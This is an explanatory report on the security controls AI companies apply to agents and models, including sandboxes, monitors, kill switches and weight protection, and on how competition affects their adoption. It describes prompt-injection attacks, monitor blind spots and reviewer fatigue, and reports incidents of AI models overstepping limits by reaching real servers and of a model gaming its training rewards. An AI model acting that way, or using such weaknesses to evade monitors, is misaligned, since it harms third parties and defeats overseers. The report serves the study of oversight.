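# Voluntary security controls at AI companies and how competition affects their adoption

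## AI agents, security controls and what makes a control voluntary

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, switched off live internet access for all of its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models, after finding that some models had acted on outside websites in unintended ways. Until then, Search Engine Journal reported, the cutoff had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. No law in force named that measure, so the case raises the question of why Anthropic chose to take it then rather than earlier, and when competitors with similar models were free not to.

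AI companies decide for themselves on most of the measures that confine, monitor and restrict their AI agents, and their choices differ. Competition is one possible reason. Controls take money or time, or make agents less useful, so a company that adopts them when its rivals do not may fall behind. But companies also differ in what their models can do, what they believe about the danger and what has already gone wrong for them, and any of these could also explain the different choices.

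### What an agent is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives a looser working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. This description covers assistants that run code, agents that browse the web or write software, and systems in which one agent assigns work to others.

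An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and can do nothing else on its own. The tools are programs that can take actions such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. The harness is the software that connects the two. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as an instruction to run a certain test. The harness runs the test and sends the model the full record so far, including the result, and the model produces the next instruction. This can continue for hundreds of rounds before the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

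A chatbot's wrong answer mostly does harm when somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can mistakenly send an email or delete a file before anyone reads the record of what it did. The harm depends heavily on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a malicious instruction that achieves little against an agent in a tight sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep the agent from reaching anything outside it) but could lead to stolen data if the same agent had broad access to files and stored passwords.

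A security control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful action by an agent or against a model. Examples include sandboxes, rules that a person must approve every payment, and monitors. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks those outside the agent's task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a real-time monitor. When it flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic therefore already had controls of this kind some weeks before its October decision to cut the internet connection.

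### Theft, hijacking and overreach

People use "AI security" for at least three different dangers, and a control that works against one may do nothing about another.

Outsiders can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can then run it on their own machines without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy or cut off their access. Developers defend against this largely as any company protects a valuable secret, by limiting how many people can access the files and how much data can leave the company's systems.

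Outsiders can also hijack a working agent without stealing anything. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its legitimate user. This works because the model receives instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. In a direct attack, the user types the malicious text. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants it in a web page, document or tool output that an agent will later read. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender whose hidden text directs the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent can read mail from strangers, see the private inbox and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the attack,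 but it would also make the agent much less useful.

Two related attacks last longer. Some agents keep a memory between tasks, and an attacker who corrupts it can influence the agent's behaviour long after the original message has gone. An attacker can also compromise a tool that many agents use. The tool can then run malicious code and, because its output goes straight into the model's working text, inject instructions at the same time.

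An agent can also overreach without any attacker involved, by pursuing a harmless request through means the user never wanted. In one of the cases behind the October decision, a Claude model met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. In an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic identified a recurring problem it calls "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. These terms describe behaviour, whether or not a model has motives. Filters against malicious input can't catch overreach of this kind, because the input isn't malicious.

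The losses also fall on different people. A company whose weights leak loses its most valuable asset, whether or not the public is harmed. A hijacked agent harms a customer, who can complain or leave. The university had no dealings with Anthropic. Self-interest alone should therefore lead companies to guard their weights well and strangers' servers less well, but this prediction needs to be checked against the companies' records.

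### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own research, testing and engineering, often before release. It includes the evaluations in the opening case, as well as an engineer's use of an agent to write code for the next model. Companies use some of the most capable models this way while the public knows little or nothing about them.

A released product gets scrutiny without anyone organising it, because customers run into its faults, journalists write about them, and outside researchers can probe it. The company also usually publishes a document about the model's capabilities and tests at release. Only the company's own staff watch an agent used inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared among developers, the businesses that deploy agents, tool providers and users, each adding safeguards at their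 own layer. A developer that runs its own agent on its own computers fills most of those roles itself, so different people are less likely to review a mistake at the next layer.

Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models in Anthropic's July incidents lacked the additional protections on its public models. Anthropic said those protections would have blocked the behaviour. Omitting them is reasonable in testing, because a test of a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what the model could do without the refusals. But containment then depends mostly on the sandbox, and in July the test environments had an internet connection that Anthropic believed they lacked.

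People outside an AI company may find out late, or never, what its agents have done. A police department in Philadelphia received a false tip from a Claude model on 18 July 2026, and the department says Anthropic discovered the submission only on 28 September. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The argument is especially persuasive for agents, because an agent on a company's internal network can reach the outside world without being released.

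### Degrees of "voluntary"

A voluntary control is a security control that no law in force requires of the company, even if the company has publicly promised it. Some voluntary controls are easier for a company to drop than others.

| Form | What the company does | What can follow if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced practice | Uses the control and tells nobody | Probably nothing, since outsiders have no promise to compare with its conduct |
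| Published company policy | Describes the control in a document that it writes and can rewrite | Critics can compare conduct with text, and the company can change the text |
| Public pledge | Promises the control to the public or to its competitors | Damage to its reputation, and an excuse for rivals who made the same promise |
| Signed accord | Puts its name to a common text with other companies or a government | Complaints or pressure from the other parties, usually with no court to enforce the text |
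| Legal duty | Does what a law in force requires | Penalties or court orders |

Real cases do not always fit into one row. Anthropic announced its internet cutoff, so the cutoff is more than an unannounced practice, but it lasts only until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic set that condition and decides when it has met it.

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of a White House task force on AI told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling the process "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force had already pointed to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but it did not make clear in its statement what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident. The demand is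 formally closer to a signed accord than to a legal duty, but a company might hesitate to treat it as voluntary because the task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary, whose agencies have their own powers and contracts.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In early December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covered a panel where neither the Utah legislator nor the privacy advocate expected one within a year. States have moved first, and the federal government has tried to override their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

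California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which the statute defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased model weights and govern internal use of their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They must also report critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a further requirement to send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The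 law therefore covers companies' internal activity, but mainly by requiring them to provide information about it.

The framework duty also covers only very large harms. The text of *California SB 53* (2025) in ETO AGORA defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false police tip falls far below that threshold. An overreaching agent could cause many small harms to strangers that the duty would barely address.

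The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must test the models, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far these duties cover an unreleased model that a company uses internally.

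New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its duties did not apply during the incidents of 2026. Illinois passed its version as SB 315. Of the three state laws, only California's clearly bound developers throughout the year.

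Under these laws, the company decides many things for itself, including whether a test environment may have a live internet connection, whether a monitor must block an action or may simply record it, which passwords an agent may hold, when a person must approve a step, and whether a model under test must carry the safeguards of the public version. Outside audits are also optional in California. Two laws that the governor signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they do not require developers to obtain an audit. The state's November proposals for mandatory baseline standards would leave fewer decisions to companies, but they need legislation first.

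SB 53 complicates the line between voluntary and compulsory controls by turning part of what used to be a company's own promise into a legal duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A company whose framework commits it to monitoring every internal agent that can reach the weights could therefore break the law by running such an agent without a monitor. If the framework says only that the company will consider monitoring where appropriate, there is very little to enforce.

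The company still writes its own framework, and it may change it later if it publishes the new version with a justification. A cautious lawyer might well advise it to promise less. The duty to comply does not cover a measure that a company announces in a research report but leaves out of its framework. Unless Anthropic's framework contains the internet cutoff or something that implies it, the company can reconnect its evaluations to the internet whenever it judges them safe.

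## How the controls on AI agents work and what they cost

An internet cutoff like Anthropic's is one of about ten controls that act on an agent at different points in its work. Suppose a developer wants to test whether an unreleased model can find a security flaw that staff have planted in a practice server. The developer puts an agent and the server in a sandbox, gives the agent instructions, lets it work for several hours and then studies the record. Anthropic's account of 31 August 2026 covers nearly every stage of such a test. Anthropic published it after Claude models reached real systems during evaluations, and admitted relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

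Some controls on AI agents follow fixed rules, and the Frontier Model Forum calls these deterministic. They work the same way whatever the model writes, so a network rule that blocks an address blocks it every time. Other controls are probabilistic, such as a classifier that scores how suspicious an action looks, and these are sometimes wrong. The Forum advises developers not to rely on detection alone, because research on prompt injection is still maturing, but it accepts that fixed rules alone may leave an agent too restricted to be useful. Developers therefore tend to combine the two kinds, which they can build into the model itself, the system and harness around it, and the tools.

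### Before the run

The developer first checks that the sandbox is sealed. Staff compare its configuration with a list of what the agent should be able to reach. Under Anthropic's practices, the model under test then examines the configuration for weaknesses and tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox, because an escape during the check could do as much damage as one during the test. The check produces a list of gaps to close, but an empty list doesn't prove that the sandbox is sealed, because a more capable model may find a gap later or somebody may change a setting. Anthropic therefore asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

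Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable. If the practice server is offline, the agent will often look for another way to finish, which makes it more likely to leave the intended area.

A sandbox can also sit inside further barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers for training: a sandbox that restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the work from the physical one) and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Extra barriers help much less if one fault can open them all. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. Its *Securing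 our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models found weaknesses even in hardened virtual machines.

When outbound traffic is blocked by default, the network drops every connection the agent tries to open unless the destination is on an approved list. In the example, the list has one entry, the interface through which the harness reaches the model. The rule works equally well against a careless agent and a hijacked one. It fails if someone approves the wrong destination, or if an approved service can forward traffic to destinations that aren't on the list.

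This control makes an agent much less useful. An agent without a connection can't read current documentation or download a software package, so the developer has to supply copies inside the sandbox. Some tests need the real internet, and for those Anthropic works with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Browsing agents can't work offline, so their developers use narrower filters. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of software that stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because attackers can use custom addresses to carry data out.

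Agents often need a password or access key to use a service. An agent that finds the key in its sandbox can copy it or use it for something else, so under Anthropic's practices, keys stay outside the sandbox. Commonly, a small program outside the sandbox receives the agent's request, attaches the key and forwards it. The agent gets the answer without seeing the key, but it can still use the service to do harm unless someone has limited the requests the program accepts. Some products offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials and can't do anything that requires an account.

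Least-privilege access means giving the agent only the files, tools and permissions that its task requires. Someone lists what the task needs, and the system refuses everything else. In the example, the agent may contact the practice server and write to one folder. These lists tend to grow because people complain when a missing permission stops an agent, but an agent with too many permissions appears to work well. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports a survey in which only 21% of executives claimed complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The figure comes from the briefing of an industry consortium that promotes agent security standards, so it may not represent companies in general.

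Credentials that expire quickly limit this accumulation. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting a permission only when a task needs it and revoking it right after, but notes that this makes agents less useful for recurring jobs such as daily calendar updates. It also describes directories of vetted tools. Users can still add tools from elsewhere, and a company can test those in a sandbox before giving them access to real data.

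The developer then writes the instructions. Anthropic asks testers to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model has a reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation, which Anthropic believes contributed to its July incidents. An instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks, but it can't guarantee compliance, because the model may misread it or give it too little weight after many hours of work.

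Developers can train a model to rank its operator's instructions above text from strangers, a method the Frontier Model Forum refers to as an instruction hierarchy. The Forum also describes CaMeL, a design that turns part of the agent's scope into a fixed rule. CaMeL converts the user's command into code in a restricted programming language. A separate program runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. This prevents text from a web page from silently taking over the command.

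### While the agent works

Suppose the agent asks to reset the practice server, which would erase another team's work. If the action requires human approval, the harness holds it until a person allows it, refuses it or redirects the agent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It works well if requests are rare and the person understands them. But if one person supervises 50 agents and each asks for approval every ten minutes, that person gets 300 requests an hour, or 12 seconds for each. The Forum warns that people may click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. It suggests that humans might step in only for consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions, though someone must then reliably identify those actions.

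Testers may repeat an evaluation thousands of times, so they can't wait for a person at every risky step. Anthropic's practices rely on a real-time monitor instead. The monitor receives the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity, along with the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the run. Anthropic's own classifier also blocks the tool call, which may prevent the harmful action.

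A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a series of innocent-looking steps that add up to harm. OpenAI paused access to a long-running model in July 2026 after limited internal use revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Monitors also depend on what a model writes down, and OpenAI acknowledges that cheating is harder to catch when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention an intention to cheat.

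OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system, which starts with checks that cost little to run and uses costlier ones on fewer cases. Small classifiers called activation probes examine the numbers inside the model as it produces text. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Another AI model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use in flagged cases. If that model also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before the system alerts a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

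OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains. On average, this catches only one in 20 of the cases the probes miss, so the sample is more useful for estimating how many such cases there are. The most sensitive traffic, from frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

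The two companies' monitors differ in when they act. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, which is much better than discovering the problem weeks later but still enough time for it to do a lot. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power models use to produce output) of the workloads it covers, although the figure varies a great deal between workloads.

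### Enforcement outside the agent

A stop command inside the code that runs an AI agent may fail if that code is faulty or the agent can change it, so some companies have moved enforcement outside that code.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room when the job requests output. If someone has terminated the job, the model produces nothing more for it. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests, so a technical fault could halt a lot of legitimate research.

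CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that Control Room stops the model, but the programs around the model may continue to run. It also reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts.

Nvidia, the chip maker, offers other organisations similar enforcement. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026. One component, OpenShell, is open-source software that works from outside both the model and the harness to limit what an agent can do. Another, Sentry, runs on a separate processor that is meant to be hidden from the agent. It inspects the agent's requests and the responses to them, checks the agent's identity and applies rules on access to data and tools. If the agent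 tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry isolates and stops it.

Because of this separation, an agent that gains control of the main processor would not automatically control the watchdog. Nvidia claims that Sentry reacts in milliseconds and that OpenShell adds minimal overhead on its Vera processor, but these are the company's own figures and it sells that hardware. The platform can't determine what an agent should be allowed to do, so the organisation using it has to write the rules, and a rule that is too broad will let a harmful action through.

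### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises 9 true alarms, misses one harmful action, and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of the alarms are real, because there are so many harmless actions that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

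If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the company has to pay for 168 hours of review every day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Finding each real case would take almost 19 hours of work. If every check took the half hour that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, the company would need 63 people.

The effect on reviewers may be worse than the expense. Someone who checks 48 alarms a day would see a real one every two or three working days. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time, finish early and never pause a researcher's run unnecessarily. But if reviewers wrongly dismiss three of the nine true alarms, the company stops only six of the ten harmful actions, even though the monitor flagged nine.

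Anthropic has documented a version of this problem in training. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers were judging training material rather than live attacks, but they faced the same temptation to dismiss flags. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

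Automatic blocking removes the wait for a reviewer, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work. Suppose that any flag ends an agent's run and that each legitimate action has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, in a run of 200 actions, and about 63% in a run of 1,000. A monitor that is tolerable for short tasks could therefore make long ones impractical, and long tasks are where agents save people the most time.

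A second check considerably raises the share of alarms that are real. Suppose another reviewer, human or automated, keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so roughly one in seven is real. However, the share of harmful actions detected falls from 90% to 81%. This is the reasoning behind layered systems such as OpenAI's.

Companies can also monitor the riskiest work first. If the million actions came from riskier work and 1,000 of them were harmful, the same monitor would raise 900 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half would be real. Anthropic considers cybersecurity evaluations unusually likely to produce dangerous behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Alarms from such tests should therefore be real far more often than alarms from ordinary office work. As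 companies extend monitoring to everything their agents do, each additional real case will probably cost more to find.

### After the run

The harness records the agent's reasoning, actions and results in a transcript, which automated monitors or people can search later for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. This review doesn't delay the agent, and reviewers can use slower and more careful methods than a live monitor. After its July incidents, Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations this way. It found no case of a model breaking out of the standard sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources, but it found configuration mistakes that models had made use of. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and Anthropic began correcting them.

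Reviewing transcripts after a run can't prevent the harm it finds, and it often covers only a sample. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. If a company reads a random 10% of its transcripts and an agent misbehaves in three runs, the company has a 27% chance of seeing at least one of those runs. Reviewing every transcript solves the sampling problem but brings back the problem of false alarms.

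A transcript is also useless as evidence if someone can alter it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend write-once storage, which allows new records but no changes to old ones.

Rollback restores an earlier saved state. In the example, the developer can return the practice server to the copy it made before the test. Rollback works only if a clean copy exists and somebody notices the problem before the company overwrites that copy. It also can't undo effects outside the company's control, such as an email that has been sent or data that a stranger has copied.

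### Outside testers

AI companies also let outside organisations test unreleased models. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices on isolation, validation, scope and live monitoring. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cybersecurity evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agent. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. Customers who use safeguarded public models don't have to follow them, because the filters on those models provide some of the protection that would otherwise have to come from the tester's sandbox and monitor.

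Anthropic can't directly see whether a partner has checked its sandbox before every run. It asks partners to commit to its published practices, but these mention no inspection and no penalty for skipping a step. The practices are also demanding for a small testing organisation, which has to build a hardened sandbox, attack it at length and run a live monitor before it can begin testing. Some organisations may decide to test less as a result, even though outside testing is itself a safeguard.

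### When the run is part of training

Developers also run agents to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software called a grader scores the results, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same sandboxes and monitors apply, but during training a control can also change the model. If training penalises only the misconduct that a monitor detects, the model may learn to misbehave less visibly. Anthropic modified its blocking classifier for this reason before using it in training. OpenAI's guidelines similarly keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

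OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument about the risks, supported by evidence. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI companies will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

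The guidelines have three parts. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, and includes attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model in training. It also calls for a live monitor that misses little and an alert that automatically pauses the affected run. According to Gibson, the operational part covers approvals, dissent, audits, escalation, the ability to roll back and a full account of the remaining risk. The third part covers incident investigations. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. According to Raj, OpenAI has since connected one piece of the guidelines to a technical control that requires research jobs running agents to be linked to an approved safety case.

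Developers can also roll back a model's training by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the model that they save regularly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, one of its most important models, after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. It changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. The company would have lost more computing time if it had noticed the problem later.

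Checking the training environments is slower. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after repair.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests why better training might be worth a month's time. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the findings don't show how often such behaviour would occur on real systems. But they suggest that better training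 can reduce the number of harmful actions that monitors and sandboxes have to stop.

### Protecting the weights

Every machine that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so the limits on access and outgoing data have to cover all of those machines.

Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Standing access is permission that an account holds all the time. An engineer without it typically submits a request with a reason and receives access for a limited period. A thief who steals the engineer's password outside that period gains much less. The control can't stop an insider with a legitimate reason for access, and it weakens if managers approve every request automatically. Limiting automated accounts' access matters more as companies give AI agents their own accounts.

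Anthropic also requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default. Companies can also limit transfer speeds. If a model's weights occupied one terabyte and a connection carried at most one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, giving the company time to notice. But companies sometimes need to move weights quickly themselves, for example to a new data centre, and every exception to the limit needs its own protection.

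The final layer is to monitor the machines themselves and detect unexpected behaviour as it happens. This also produces false alarms. How much of this a company needs depends on the attacker it expects, since measures that would stop a criminal may not stop an intelligence service.

The controls mainly take engineers' time. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This effort covered much more than the model weights, so it gives only an upper limit on the work needed to protect them. It mostly preceded the July incidents, and Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside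 testers.

### Which controls slow a company most

Companies have published costs for only a few of these controls, so this ranking depends partly on judgement. It starts with the control that probably causes the most delay for a company that trains and tests its own models.

| Rank | Control | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocking outbound traffic and rebuilding sandboxes to enforce it | Work stops during the rebuilding, and agents then lack live information and new software |
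| 2 | Human approval of risky steps | Agents wait for people, and the waiting grows with the number of agents |
| 3 | Real-time monitors | Extra computing, review of alarms and wrongly ended runs |
| 4 | Protection of weights | A large initial effort, then slower access for engineers |
| 5 | Least-privilege access | Missing permissions interrupt tasks, and staff have to maintain the lists |
| 6 | Rollback | Days of lost work, but only after something goes wrong |
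| 7 | Checking that the sandbox is sealed | Long tests at first, then a short check before each evaluation |
| 8 | Later review of transcripts | Computing and staff time, but no run has to wait |
| 9 | Keeping credentials outside | Setting up each service once |
| 10 | Stating the scope as instructions | Minutes of writing |

The evidence is strongest for the entries at the top of the table. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of its workloads had still not moved to safer environments. After a network fault in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

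The ranking of these controls would change for other kinds of work. A company that sells a browsing agent can't block internet access without making the product useless. An overnight training run may never need a person's approval. Monitoring would rank higher for long tasks, because false alarms end more of them.

Competition should put the most pressure on the controls near the top, because a rival could save weeks by omitting them. It is a much weaker explanation for missing controls near the bottom, such as explicit boundaries in the prompt, which would have taken a few minutes to write. Anthropic listed these boundaries among the layers it had needed before July.

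## Which companies have adopted which controls

Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's sandboxes or monitors, so researchers who compare companies count what the companies disclose in product documentation, safety frameworks, research posts and answers to questionnaires. Three large comparisons of this kind use evidence from the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and June 2026. They overlap only partly with the ten controls ranked above, and they miss any control a company hasn't disclosed.

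### Agents that customers can buy

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on commercial agents. It documents 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers began with 95 candidates found by AI models, and checked the list against other databases and with two experts on Chinese products.

To qualify for the sample, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, plan towards a broad goal, change things through its tools and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through heavy search traffic or a company valuation of at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use the agent for general purposes without engineering skills. The sample has 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate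 a browser or computer, and 13 business platforms on which customers build their own agents. It excludes agents that companies use only internally, so it provides no evidence about internal deployment.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each person handled certain topics across all 30 agents, which helps keep the standard consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. They wrote "none found" when they found nothing about a feature, and "none" only when they had confirmed it was absent.

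| Safety feature | Agents with public documentation of it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or other programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

A safety evaluation of the agent itself tests the model together with its tools and harness. According to the AI Agent Index's project page, four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy in its sample have a published evaluation of this kind. These are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the other nine have none. (The paper's main findings also count four, but one of its case studies counts only two.)

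Twenty agents have a documented way to stop them, but four autonomous agents do not: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and the developers of just four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. If the researchers overlooked a control, the developer usually didn't point it out. The index is also skewed towards large companies and may miss documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. By December 2026 it was nearly a year old, and the market had been changing quickly: 24 of the 30 agents had appeared or gained major new agent features in 2024 or 2025.

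### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include adversarial testing, watermarks, public reporting and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far the companies' own public documents showed that they had kept the commitments, using evidence collected up to 31 December 2024.

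The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if its documents contained enough evidence, and no point if they were vague or the search found nothing. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, since it is hard to say what would count as "empowering" a safety team.

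OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had the least time to act on its promise.

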